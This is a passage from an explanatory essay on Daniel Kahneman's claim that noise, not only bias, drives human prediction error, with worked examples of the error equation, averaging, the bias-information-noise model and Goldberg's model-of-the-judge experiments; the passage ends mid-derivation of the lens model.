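# Noise and bias in human prediction: Kahneman's argument and when AI improves decisions

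## What Kahneman claimed, and what bias and noise are

People who judge and predict for a living make two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is systematic error, the average gap between judgments and the truth. A doctor who overestimates the risk of cancer in patient after patient is biased. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case, whether they come from different people or from one person at different times. For example, several doctors might give the same patient widely different risks. Psychologists spent several decades mainly on bias. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in Economics for bringing research on judgment into that field, argued late in his career that noise deserved far more attention, and that freedom from noise was a strong reason to let algorithms make predictions.

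### The 2017 remarks

Kahneman put the argument most boldly in September 2017, at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference on the economics of artificial intelligence, in reply to a paper by the behavioural economist Colin Camerer. The conference volume contains Camerer's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (2019), and a lightly edited transcript of Kahneman's reply, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019). The noise argument takes up less than a page of the reply.

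Another speaker had suggested that evaluating outcomes would remain a human job, and Kahneman saw no reason why it should. People shown the same options twice often choose differently. Kahneman said a program that observed one person's choices would choose better for that person than the person does, because it would be free of noise.

Kahneman then described a finding about predictions that he called fundamental. Several clinicians each predict an outcome for many patients. A researcher fits a simple equation to one clinician's predictions to approximate the weight that clinician gives each symptom or test score. The researcher uses no data on what happened to the patients, yet the equation predicts their outcomes better than the clinician does. The equation is called a model of the judge, and the method is known as bootstrapping. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg did much of the early work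 on it.

Kahneman concluded from this that "most of the errors that people make are better viewed as random noise". He advised organisations to replace people with algorithms whenever possible, even algorithms that do not do very well, because removing the noise is enough to beat people. Where no algorithm can take over, he advised people to imitate one by working through each case in a regular and disciplined way.

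These claims need separate evidence. The success of a model of the judge suggests that noise does damage. The equation was fitted only to the clinician's judgments, so it has no information about the patients that the clinician lacked. The most likely reason it predicts better is that it applies the clinician's own policy the same way every time. But this does not show that noise does more damage than bias, because the equation also copies the clinician's biases. Camerer also reports these comparisons as correlations with the outcome, and a constant bias does not change a correlation.

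Kahneman's wording on noise and bias varied. In the talk, he conceded in passing that "there is bias", according to Equitable Growth's rough transcript, *Danny Kahneman on AI versus Humans*. The phrase is missing from the printed version. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him to compare the two in November 2018, he said it was "hard to say what there is more of, noise or bias" (Conversations with Tyler, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*). He was certain only that people had overestimated bias at the expense of noise. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their 2021 book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that noise is sometimes the more important problem.

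The advice to replace people "whenever possible" also goes further than the finding about clinicians. A formula that gave every patient the same risk would have no noise, but it would be useless to a doctor. An algorithm predicts better than a person only if the noise it removes outweighs any bias it adds and any knowledge it lacks, which will vary by task.

The advice to imitate an algorithm had the least direct support. Kahneman's main example was the structured job interview, in which interviewers rate each quality separately and hold back their overall verdict until the end. Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, though neither predicts it well. He extended the idea to decisions of all kinds, but in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022) he admitted that a fair amount of this advice was speculative and not yet tested.

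### Several doctors and one scan

Suppose five radiologists look at the same chest scan and each estimates the probability that a small shadow on it is cancer. They write 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 percent. That scatter is noise, and the hospital can measure it without learning whether the patient has cancer. To measure bias, the hospital has to collect estimates for many such scans, wait for the biopsies, and compare the estimates with the results. If the estimates average 30 percent across all the scans and only 20 percent of the shadows are malignant, the group has an upward bias of ten percentage points.

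Kahneman and colleagues make the same point with a shooting target. From the front, an observer can see how far the shots fall from the bullseye and how widely they spread. From the back, the observer can't see the bullseye but can see the spread just as clearly. Researchers can therefore study noise in judgments even when nobody will ever know the right answer.

Noise comes in three types, all of which could be at work among the five radiologists:

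- Level noise is the difference between judges in their average severity or optimism. One radiologist gives higher numbers than the others on nearly every scan.
- Pattern noise is the difference between judges in how they respond to particular cases, after their average levels are allowed for. Two radiologists have the same average, but one worries more about shadows in smokers and the other about shadows with ragged edges.
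- Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. A radiologist gives the scan 20 percent on Monday morning and 35 percent on Friday afternoon.

In *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Kahneman said he considered pattern noise the largest of these. Dlugos and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, follow Kahneman's book in treating occasion noise as a subtype of pattern noise, alongside a "stable" subtype that recurs each time. They list stress, fatigue, hunger and workload among the causes of occasion noise. Treating occasion noise separately is useful in practice because a doctor who works alone still has it, whereas level noise and pattern noise exist only in comparison with other doctors.

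One person's bias can also be part of a group's noise. If one radiologist always guesses ten points too high and a colleague always guesses ten points too low, each is biased, but their errors cancel out on average. The guess a patient gets still depends on who is on duty. Kahneman told the Clearer Thinking podcast that such differences between people's biases are an important source of noise. The claim that "most error is noise" is therefore easier to defend about a whole profession than about any one member of it. For the same reason, a model of one judge removes that person's inconsistency but keeps their general severity, while a single algorithm for a whole department also removes the differences between colleagues.

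Not all variation is unwanted. Kahneman was happy for committee members to start from different views and sources of knowledge, so long as the final decision did not depend on luck. Bias and noise also do not cover every failing. He told Cowen that failing to collect available information is a common mistake that is not exactly either one, although it tends to produce noise. Bias and noise leave out information, meaning the part of the variation in predictions that tracks what actually happens. A radiologist who wrote "20 percent" on every scan in the example above would have no bias and no noise, but the predictions would provide no information because they would not vary from scan to scan.

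### Predictions, choices and values

Noise can affect predictions, choices and judgments of value, but the evidence is strongest for predictions. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction as using known information to generate new information, which includes diagnosing something already present as well as forecasting. In their example, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. This is a prediction, and a biopsy can check it. Whether to do the biopsy is a choice that depends on the prediction and on a value judgment about how bad it would be to miss a cancer or to cut into a healthy patient.

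In their notation the decision-maker picks the action *x* that gives the largest value of

∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ | *s*)

where θ is the unknown state of the patient, *s* is the signal from the scan, *F*(θ | *s*) gives the probabilities of the possible states in the light of that signal, and *u* is the payoff from each action in each state. Better prediction improves *F*. It does nothing to settle *u*. Agrawal and colleagues reserve the word "judgment" for working out *u*, and they assume that only humans can do it. Kahneman used "judgment" much more broadly, for any measurement in which the instrument is a human mind, and in 2017 he was disputing just this sort of assumption about humans.

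Kahneman's argument is weaker for choices than for predictions. Researchers can compare predictions with outcomes to find out whether removing noise made them more accurate. A program that smooths out a person's choices makes them more consistent, but whether it improves them depends on whether the person's typical choice was good, which often can't be determined from outcomes. Many professional decisions involve both prediction and choice. A prison sentence reflects a forecast of reoffending and a view of what the crime deserves, so judges' disagreement over sentences is partly disagreement about values.

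### From Meehl's comparison to *Noise*

Researchers were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before noise audits or machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

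Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in his short 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. After a correction to one study that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians, the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in every comparison, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Researchers had expected the formulas to set a minimum that any experienced clinician would exceed, but Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, quoted by Camerer, wrote that the formulas turned out to set an upper limit.

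By 1996 there were 136 such comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. (Camerer cites a version of the review published in 2000 and gives 117 studies, with clinicians ahead in six.) The ties matter for Kahneman's advice because they are a good reason to use a formula where it is cheaper, but they do not show that people do so badly that almost any algorithm will beat them.

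In every study in the review, the clinician had all the data the formula used, and in most the clinician had more, so the formulas did not win by having more information. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation with only two inputs, an aptitude test score and the high school record, did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

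The formulas were all exactly repeatable, which fits the idea that their advantage came from having no noise. But Grove and Meehl found that formulas with statistically chosen weights did best, while plain unweighted sums seemed to do less well. Unweighted sums are just as repeatable, so consistency cannot fully explain the advantage. An actuarial formula, a rule for combining cues that is derived from recorded outcomes, can also draw more information from the same facts than a person does. In 1986 Meehl compared the clinician to a shopper who guesses the total price of a heap of groceries by eye. He wrote that people can neither find the best weights nor apply their own weights consistently.

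A second line of research began in the late 1960s, when Kahneman and Amos Tversky started to catalogue the mental shortcuts that skew judgment in predictable directions. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought that work to a mass readership in 2011. In the 2017 remarks he said that he might be "partly responsible" for bias now being the first explanation people give for error. He later told the Clearer Thinking podcast that he had completely neglected the variability of judgment for most of his career. He changed his mind after a consulting job at an insurance company, where underwriters disagreed far more than their managers expected. He eventually wrote *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony, a professor of strategy, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

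### Less noise, less bias or more information

In a public conversation with Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT in April 2018, Kahneman came closest to saying that AI improves decisions mainly by removing noise. "The big advantage that algorithms have over humans is that they don't have noise," he said, as Relihan reports in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* He wanted machines to make the final decision and people to act as a fail-safe. For instance, a bank employee might block a loan after learning that the applicant had once been arrested for fraud. If people could overrule the algorithm freely, he expected them to do it too often and because of noisy impressions.

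In 2017, Kahneman also praised machine learning for finding signal in what psychologists write off as noise, by which he meant variation that a theory fails to explain, not scatter between judges. He said psychologists are content with theories that explain very little of the variation in their data, and he was surprised that the conference had not made more of machine learning's ability to explain the rest. In 2021 he told the Clearer Thinking podcast that machine learning is as free of noise as the older statistical rules and, with enough data, more accurate. If the two are equally consistent, something other than consistency must explain the extra accuracy. A year later he told Frueh that algorithms are also easier to correct than human judgment, and that their biases are easier to see because noise doesn't obscure them. But he had told The Conversation in 2021 that AI was not yet ready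 for many of the fields in which people exercise judgment.

"Algorithm" refers to several different things in these statements. The clinical studies mostly tested statistical formulas with a few inputs. A machine-learning model trained on outcomes can use thousands of inputs and find combinations that nobody specified. A language model generates text, often picking its words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question.

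AI could therefore improve predictions in three ways, each of which would help in different cases. If AI helps by reducing noise, it should help most where professionals disagree most with each other and with their own earlier judgments. A simple formula, or the average of several people's judgments, should then do nearly as well as a complex formula. Kahneman told Cowen that averaging the judgments of twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise in a premium but leave the bias.

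If an algorithm's advantage over a person comes from less bias, a panel of people will not match it, because its members share the bias. An algorithm trained on outcomes can correct that bias if the outcome data are sound. Kahneman's own counterexample was crime prediction, where a model trained on arrests will reproduce any bias in those arrests.

If the gain comes from more information, it should grow with the amount of data, and the elaborate model should beat the crude one. The elaborate model should also beat the panel's average, even when the panel has no bias and hardly any noise left, because it uses information that no panel member noticed in the cases.

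## How noise and bias add up to error

Comparing a consistent algorithm with an inconsistent person requires one measure of error that includes both noise and bias. The usual choice is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. Kahneman took it from the theory of measurement. He told Clearer Thinking that the theory was more than 200 years old and associated with the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 10 counts as much as four errors of 5.

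### The error equation

Suppose a building firm has whichever estimator is free predict how many days each repair job will take. On average the estimates are 5 days too long, so the bias is 5 days. The errors have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that average) of 12 days, so the noise is 12 days.

Call the error on one job *e* and the average error *b*. Any single error is the sum of the bias and a remainder:

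*e* = *b* + (*e* − *b*)

Squaring both sides gives

*e*² = *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *b*) + (*e* − *b*)²

Now average over many jobs. The remainder (*e* − *b*) is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of the last term is the square of the standard deviation. What is left is the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error of the firm's estimators is 25 + 144 = 169. Suppose the firm could instead buy a noise-free algorithm that overestimates every job by 8 days. Its mean squared error would be 64, so it would beat the estimators even though its bias is larger than theirs. A noise-free algorithm beats a person whenever its bias is smaller than the square root of the person's mean squared error. Here that limit is 13 days, more than twice the estimators' bias of 5 days. Kahneman was therefore right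 in 2017 that an algorithm can do rather badly and still beat people.

Squaring also means that a cut to the larger component reduces error more than an equal cut to the smaller one. Removing all 5 days of the estimators' bias would cut their error by 25, while reducing their noise by the same 5 days, from 12 to 7, would cut it by 95. In an interview with Evan Nesterak (*A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*), Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, and said he suspected that noise was the more severe problem in many situations. That doesn't follow from the equation, which gives the same error of 169 for estimators with a bias of 12 and a noise of 5. In that case, the firm should work on their bias.

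Bias and noise count equally in the equation, but bias is easier for the firm to remove. Once the firm has compared enough estimates with the actual durations, it can subtract 8 days from each of the algorithm's estimates and 5 days from each of the estimators'. That would reduce the algorithm's error to zero but the estimators' only to 144.

No real algorithm would reach zero error, because the length of a job also depends on weather and late deliveries that nobody can foresee. If their effect has a standard deviation of 20 days, it adds 400 to everyone's error. The estimators' error is then 569 and the algorithm's is 464. The gap is still 105, but the algorithm's error is now 18 percent lower than the estimators' instead of 62 percent lower. This may partly explain why, as Kahneman told Clearer Thinking, rules outperform human judgment in many situations "but never by very much".

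### Averaging, and the parts of noise

The firm could also reduce noise without an algorithm. If four estimators judge a job independently and the firm averages their estimates, the square of the noise falls to a quarter, from 144 to 36. The bias stays at 5, so the error is 25 + 36 = 61, slightly better than the algorithm's 64. With three estimators the error would be 73. With 100 it would be about 26, and adding more could not bring it below 25, the square of the bias.

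These figures depend on the estimators' errors being independent. If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, the squared noise in the average of *n* people is

noise² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]

If the panelists' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the four-person panel's error rises to about 72 and the algorithm is again more accurate. The firm would need six people to get back to 61. The firm should therefore collect the estimates before anyone discusses the job. Kahneman told Clearer Thinking that the first person to speak in a meeting strongly influences the second, which hides the disagreement without removing the error.

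The same method splits noise into its level, pattern and occasion parts. If each part is measured from the average of the one before, the cross terms disappear again, and

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose the firm's estimators have level noise of 4 days, pattern noise of 8 and occasion noise of 8. The squares of these numbers are 16, 64 and 64, for a total of 144. The table shows how much of each part remains under different remedies.

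| Source of the estimate | Bias² | Level² | Pattern² | Occasion² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimator, asked once | 25 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 169 |
| The same estimator, asked four times and averaged | 25 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 121 |
| An exact copy of one estimator, without occasion noise | 25 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 105 |
| Four independent estimators, averaged | 25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 61 |
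| The noise-free algorithm | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Asking the same estimator repeatedly helps less than asking different people, and it helps only if the estimator forgets the earlier answers. The exact copy is an idealised model of the judge. It removes only occasion noise, so in this example it is more accurate than the estimator but less accurate than the algorithm. A real model of the judge is usually a simple equation that can't reproduce every quirk, so it also removes some pattern noise, along with any useful knowledge in the pattern.

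### Where the break-even rule fails

The 13-day rule assumes that each job matters separately, that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, and that an estimate that is too long does as much harm as one that is too short by the same amount. At least one of these assumptions is often false.

Suppose the firm only needs to predict the average length of its next 100 jobs, to decide how many workers to hire. The estimators' noise nearly cancels over 100 jobs. Its square falls from 144 to 1.44, so their error in predicting the average is about 26. The algorithm's bias is the same on every job, so its error is still 64, which is now larger than the estimators'. If a single estimator handles all 100 jobs, that person's general tendency to estimate high or low does not cancel, but the expected error is about 42, still less than the algorithm's.

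According to the book-summary publisher ReadinGraphics, *Noise* replies that errors in a noisy system add up, because overcharging one insurance client does not make up for undercharging another. This is correct for most of the decisions Kahneman wrote about. An overcharged client may go elsewhere while an undercharged one stays and costs the insurer money, and one offender's overly long sentence does not comfort the victim of another offender whose sentence was too short. But the reply does not apply when what matters is a total or an average, as in the firm's staffing plan. A biased algorithm can then be much worse than noisy people.

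The direction of a bias matters when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. Suppose the firm pays penalties for finishing late, so that underestimating a job by a day costs three times as much as overestimating it by a day. Let one unit be the cost of overestimating by a day. If the estimators' errors follow a bell curve, they cost the firm an average of about 15.8 units per job. An algorithm that always overestimates by 8 days costs only 8 units per job, about half as much as the estimators. One that always underestimates by 8 days costs 24 units, about half again as much as the estimators, although both algorithms have a mean squared error of 64.

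Many predictions feed into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the firm takes only jobs that it expects to finish within 60 days. The algorithm that overestimates by 8 days wrongly rejects every job that would take between 52 and 60 days, and makes no other mistakes. The estimators make mistakes in both directions, mostly on jobs close to the limit. If jobs of all lengths around the limit are equally common, the number of wrong decisions is proportional to the average size of the errors, not the average of their squares. That average is 8 days for the algorithm and about 10.4 for the estimators, so the algorithm still makes fewer wrong decisions, but the break-even bias falls from 13 days to 10.4. If most jobs would take between 52 and 60 days, the estimators make fewer wrong decisions, because they would accept nearly half of the jobs that the algorithm rejects.

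Kahneman's argument is strongest when the firm only wants to rank jobs by length, because a constant bias doesn't change the order. If two jobs really differ by 10 days and a different estimator judges each, the estimators will put them in the wrong order about 28 percent of the time, while the algorithm never will.

### Information as a third term

The error equation can make a useless rule look good. If the firm predicted the average length of 40 days for every job, it would have no noise and no average error. But if the true lengths have a standard deviation of 20 days, its mean squared error would be 400, more than twice the estimators' 169. The break-even rule therefore works only if "bias" means the typical size of an algorithm's errors on individual jobs, not the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

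Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) deal with this in *Bias, Information, Noise* by adding information as a third term. They illustrate it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability that both tosses come up heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should always say 25 percent. One who has seen the first toss should say 0 percent after tails and 50 percent after heads. This variation is information rather than bias or noise, because it tracks the outcome. A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one and also says 0 or 50 percent. These predictions vary just as much, but all of their variation is noise.

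In the coin game, Satopää and colleagues measure information by the covariance between predictions and outcomes, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Noise is whatever variance in the predictions is left over. With those definitions, a little algebra gives

mean squared error = bias² + noise + (variance of outcomes − information)

Noise is not squared here because it is already defined as a variance. The variance of the outcomes in the coin game is 0.1875. For probability forecasts, mean squared error is called the Brier score, and a lower score is better. The forecaster who always says 25 percent scores 0.1875, the one who has seen the first toss scores 0.125, and the one misled by the unrelated toss scores 0.25.

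A fourth forecaster sees one real toss and one unrelated toss, takes both to be real, and says 100 percent after two heads and 0 percent otherwise. The information again lowers the score by 0.0625, but noise adds 0.125, so the score is 0.25. Always saying 25 percent does better, which illustrates Kahneman's point, but the forecaster would do better still by ignoring only the unrelated toss. A consistent rule that ignores information beats a person when, and only when, the person's noise adds more error than their information removes.

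Disagreement between forecasters may therefore contain useful information. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) note in *Partial Information Framework* that standard statistical models treat variation between forecasters as measurement error. In their own model, forecasters differ because they know different things or use different parts of what they know, and a forecaster whose predictions vary more is better informed. Averaging can lose some of this information, as the coin game shows. If one forecaster sees the first toss come up heads and the other sees the second come up heads, each gives a 50 percent chance that both tosses were heads. Their average is also 50 percent, even though together they have seen two heads. Over many games the average scores about 0.094, which is better than either forecaster alone, but someone who pooled their observations would score zero.

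They tried their approach on probability forecasts of political events and on 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. In both cases it combined the predictions more accurately than methods that assume measurement error. The students had all seen the same photographs, so any differences in information must have come from what they noticed. The model treats all their disagreement as information, so the result does not show that their guesses were free of noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, compared ways to combine political forecasts, allowing for both noise and differences in information. It found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information.

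More information does not always make an algorithm more accurate, because the algorithm has to learn from limited data how to use it. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, use an equation that looks like Kahneman's but describes something else:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a researcher fitted the same kind of model to many samples of data, bias would be the gap between the models' average prediction and the truth, and variance would be how much the predictions changed from one sample to the next. Noise here means the randomness in outcomes that no model can predict. A flexible model has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but it has high variance because it also fits chance patterns in its sample. Methods that reduce bias tend to increase variance, and vice versa.

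The main example is a shop that needs to know which customers are still active. One method fitted an elaborate probability model to 40 weeks of purchases. The other classed customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. Over the next 40 weeks, the model classified 75 percent of clothing customers, 74 percent of airline customers and 77 percent of music customers correctly. The simple rule classified 83, 77 and 77 percent correctly, but it still relied on human knowledge, because experienced managers had recommended the cut-off periods.

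*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports 20 comparisons in which simple rules predicted new cases better on average than multiple regression, the standard way of finding the best weights for several cues. One of these rules stopped at the first cue that favoured one option, and used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. These results can be reconciled with Grove and Meehl's finding that formulas with statistically chosen weights did best, because unweighted sums do well mainly when outcomes are hard to predict, the cues overlap and there are no more than about ten cases per cue. With more data, a complex model has less variance and can make better use of its information.

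Even an algorithm called noise-free can have variance. A trained model may give the same answer every time, but it might have given a different one if its developers had happened to collect different data. This chance variation arises once, during training, and then becomes part of the model's fixed error on every case, so running the model twice would not reveal it.

### Random error that produces bias

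The noise described so far doesn't affect the average judgment, but random error inside a person's head can shift it. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate how likely an event is by searching their memory for episodes in which it happened. For each episode they check, there is a small probability *d* that they misremember whether the event happened.

If the true proportion is *p*, people correctly recall the event in a share (1 − *d*)*p* of all episodes and wrongly recall it in a share *d*(1 − *p*). The average estimate is the sum of the two:

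(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

With *d* = 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.9 gets an average estimate of 0.82, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.18. Only a probability of 0.5 stays the same. This happens because people have many chances to forget a common event and few chances to imagine it, while the reverse is true of a rare event. Psychologists have long known that people's estimates stay too close to the middle of the scale, which they call conservatism.

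Under the error equation, most of this error is bias. If a person searches 100 episodes, the estimates for the event with a probability of 0.9 scatter with a standard deviation of 0.03 around an average that is 0.08 too low. Bias then makes up almost 90 percent of the mean squared error, although all of the error began as random slips of memory. Averaging many people's estimates would not remove the bias, because the average would still be 0.82.

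Costello and Watts tested the idea with a sum in which the slips should cancel. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability of both, minus the probability of at least one, is zero. In their model, people's average estimates should also give zero, because *d* is added twice and subtracted twice. They used 83 people's estimates for 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as cloudy and cold, and the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49 percent of cases, the same people had rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts, which can't be true of any two events.

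Another theory that Costello and Watts discuss can also explain this result. In that theory, people judge "A and B" by averaging their estimates for A and B with extra weight on the lower one, and "A or B" with extra weight on the higher one. If the extra weight is the same in both, the sum is again zero. A second experiment used sums that should each leave exactly one *d* over under the memory model, and the remainders were about the same, as predicted. Costello and Watts acknowledge that the model covers only some of the known biases in probability judgment.

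Random error can also look like bias when researchers group answers by reported confidence. Suppose a person taking a quiz feels 70 percent confident on a third of the questions, 80 percent on another third and 90 percent on the rest, and is right exactly that often. But the confidence the person reports is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Every report of 100 percent then comes from a question where the person felt 90 percent confident, so only 90 percent of those answers are right and the person looks overconfident. Every report of 60 percent comes from a question where the person felt 70 percent confident, so 70 percent of those answers are right and the person looks underconfident. Overall, reported confidence and accuracy both average 80 percent.

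Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data showed overconfidence when sorted by people's stated probability and underconfidence when sorted by the objective probability. A model that adds random error to accurate inner judgments reproduced both patterns.

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, counts this among several cases in which researchers mistook random error for bias. Another of his examples is a well-known study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as heart disease. Other researchers repeated the study, and the pattern seemed to reverse when they predicted the true numbers from the estimates instead of the estimates from the true numbers.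 Gigerenzer concludes that there was no systematic error, but scatter equally likely to go either way would have left the average estimate for each cause correct. Something must have pulled the averages towards the middle, perhaps slips like those in Costello and Watts's model, or students guessing a typical number when they had no idea. An average estimate that is too high is bias under the error equation whatever its origin, and a bigger panel of students would not correct it.

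Random error does not explain all overconfidence either. Budescu and colleagues (1997) worked out how much apparent overconfidence random error alone would create, and found clearly more than that in a new study. Harvey (1997) objected that the random-error explanation applied to a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had originally set out to explain. In the quiz example, for instance, random misreporting made the person look overconfident at the top of the scale but did not raise average confidence above average accuracy. Gigerenzer attributes this excess of average confidence over average accuracy to researchers choosing trick questions, and cites a review of 130 studies in which it practically disappeared when the questions were representative. Harvey wrote that some of it remained even with representative questions.

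### What counts as bias

Psychological biases can also produce noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that "bias" can mean either an average error or a psychological mechanism that pushes a person towards a certain mistake. The mechanism doesn't always produce an average error. Suppose the firm's estimators all give too much weight to the first number they hear about a job, which psychologists call anchoring. If the customer always opens with an optimistic guess, everyone's estimate is too short, which is bias. But if each estimator happens to hear a different number, anchoring makes their estimates differ from one another, and this variation is noise. Kahneman could therefore say that noise causes most error without taking back his earlier work on psychological biases, since those biases may produce much of the noise.

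How much of an error counts as bias also depends on the cases over which a researcher averages. The table of remedies assumed that the estimators had no shared errors, meaning mistakes that all of them make on the same job. Suppose instead that they all underestimate jobs with hidden damp and overestimate jobs in new buildings, and that these errors cancel over the year. Say that such shared errors account for 80 of the 144 points that the error equation assigned to noise, and that real disagreement between estimators accounts for the other 64. The total is still 169:

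mean squared error = average bias² + shared errors on particular jobs + disagreement = 25 + 80 + 64

If the firm averages the errors over all its jobs, bias makes up 25 points, or 15 percent of the total. If it averages the estimators' errors separately for each job, as in Kahneman's picture of several shots at one target, bias makes up 105 points, or 62 percent. Both results come from the same estimates, so a claim that most error is noise could be true under the first definition of bias and false under the second.

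The definition matters for the statistical model that Satopää and colleagues built to estimate bias, information and noise from forecasters' records. The model gives each group of forecasters a single level of bias across all questions and counts any variation unrelated to the outcomes as noise. A mistake that everyone makes on one question can therefore be counted as noise. Judging each question separately would not solve this. If forecasters give an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, they may have been biased or merely unlucky, and Satopää and colleagues call separating the two for a single event "arguably impossible". In their model, the benefit of reducing noise also depends on the levels of bias and information, so the share of an improvement attributed to each of the three depends on the order in which they are calculated. They average over all six possible orders, which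 is reasonable but only a convention.

A noise audit at the building firm would detect only the 64 points that come from disagreement between estimators, not the errors they share. Averaging four estimators would cut the 64 points to 16 and leave an error of 121, not the 61 in the table, so the panel would now be less accurate than the algorithm. Even averaging an unlimited number of estimators would leave an error of 105. To reduce it further, the firm would need either to correct for the jobs that all its estimators misjudge or to use an algorithm that has learned from past jobs how much time damp adds.

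## Experiments that pit judges against models of themselves

Kahneman based his 2017 claim on experiments in which a model fitted only to a person's own judgments predicted better than the person did. Some of these experiments also tested the average of many judges' predictions and formulas derived from outcomes, so their results can be used to estimate roughly how much of people's error comes from noise and how much from mistakes they share.

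### Building the model

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychotic patients, who had lost contact with reality, from neurotic patients, who were disturbed but still in touch with it. The psychologists saw only the results of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives each patient 11 scores. Building a model of one psychologist took four steps:

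1. List the 11 scores for every patient. These are the cues.
2. Have the psychologist rate every patient from least to most psychotic on the basis of those scores.
3. Use linear regression to find the 11 weights that make a weighted sum of the scores match the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible.
4. Apply those weights to each patient's scores, and use the resulting sums in place of the psychologist's ratings.

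Goldberg needed the patients' real diagnoses only afterwards, to check whether the psychologist or the formula had been more accurate.

Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, had already suggested using such formulas in 1923 to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind", according to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

Goldberg meant the method for organisations that have no good records of outcomes. One example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges each caller's risk but only occasionally learns what happened. Where good records exist, Goldberg recommended an actuarial formula and wanted experts to spend their time looking for new cues.

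### When the model beats the judge

A draft of *Noise* presented Goldberg's work as an application of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. Kahneman recalled in *Kahneman response* (2022) that he spent months trying to explain the lens model to general readers, then gave up and cut every mention of it. But the framework's central equation gives the exact conditions under which a model of the judge will outperform the judge.

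In the lens model, the judge can't see the outcome and has to infer it from cues. A researcher fits two formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the judgments. The judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgments and outcomes, is then

accuracy = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √[(1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²)]

The terms are all correlations:

- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them.
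- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the model of the judge.
- *G* is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the way that predicts outcomes best.
- *C* is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning the parts of the judgments and the outcomes that the two formulas miss.

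The equation follows from splitting each judgment and each outcome into a formula part and a leftover. Regression ensures that the leftovers have no correlation with any weighted sum of the cues, so judgments can correlate with outcomes only through the two formula parts or the two leftovers. If judgments and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula parts have standard deviations of *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ, and the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₛ²) and √(1 − *R*ₑ²). Each term in the equation is the product of a pair's two standard deviations and the correlation between them, which is *G* for the formula parts and *C* for the leftovers.

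The model of the judge has no leftover and is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is simply *G* *R*ₑ. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from this shows that the model wins when

*G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √[(1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²)]
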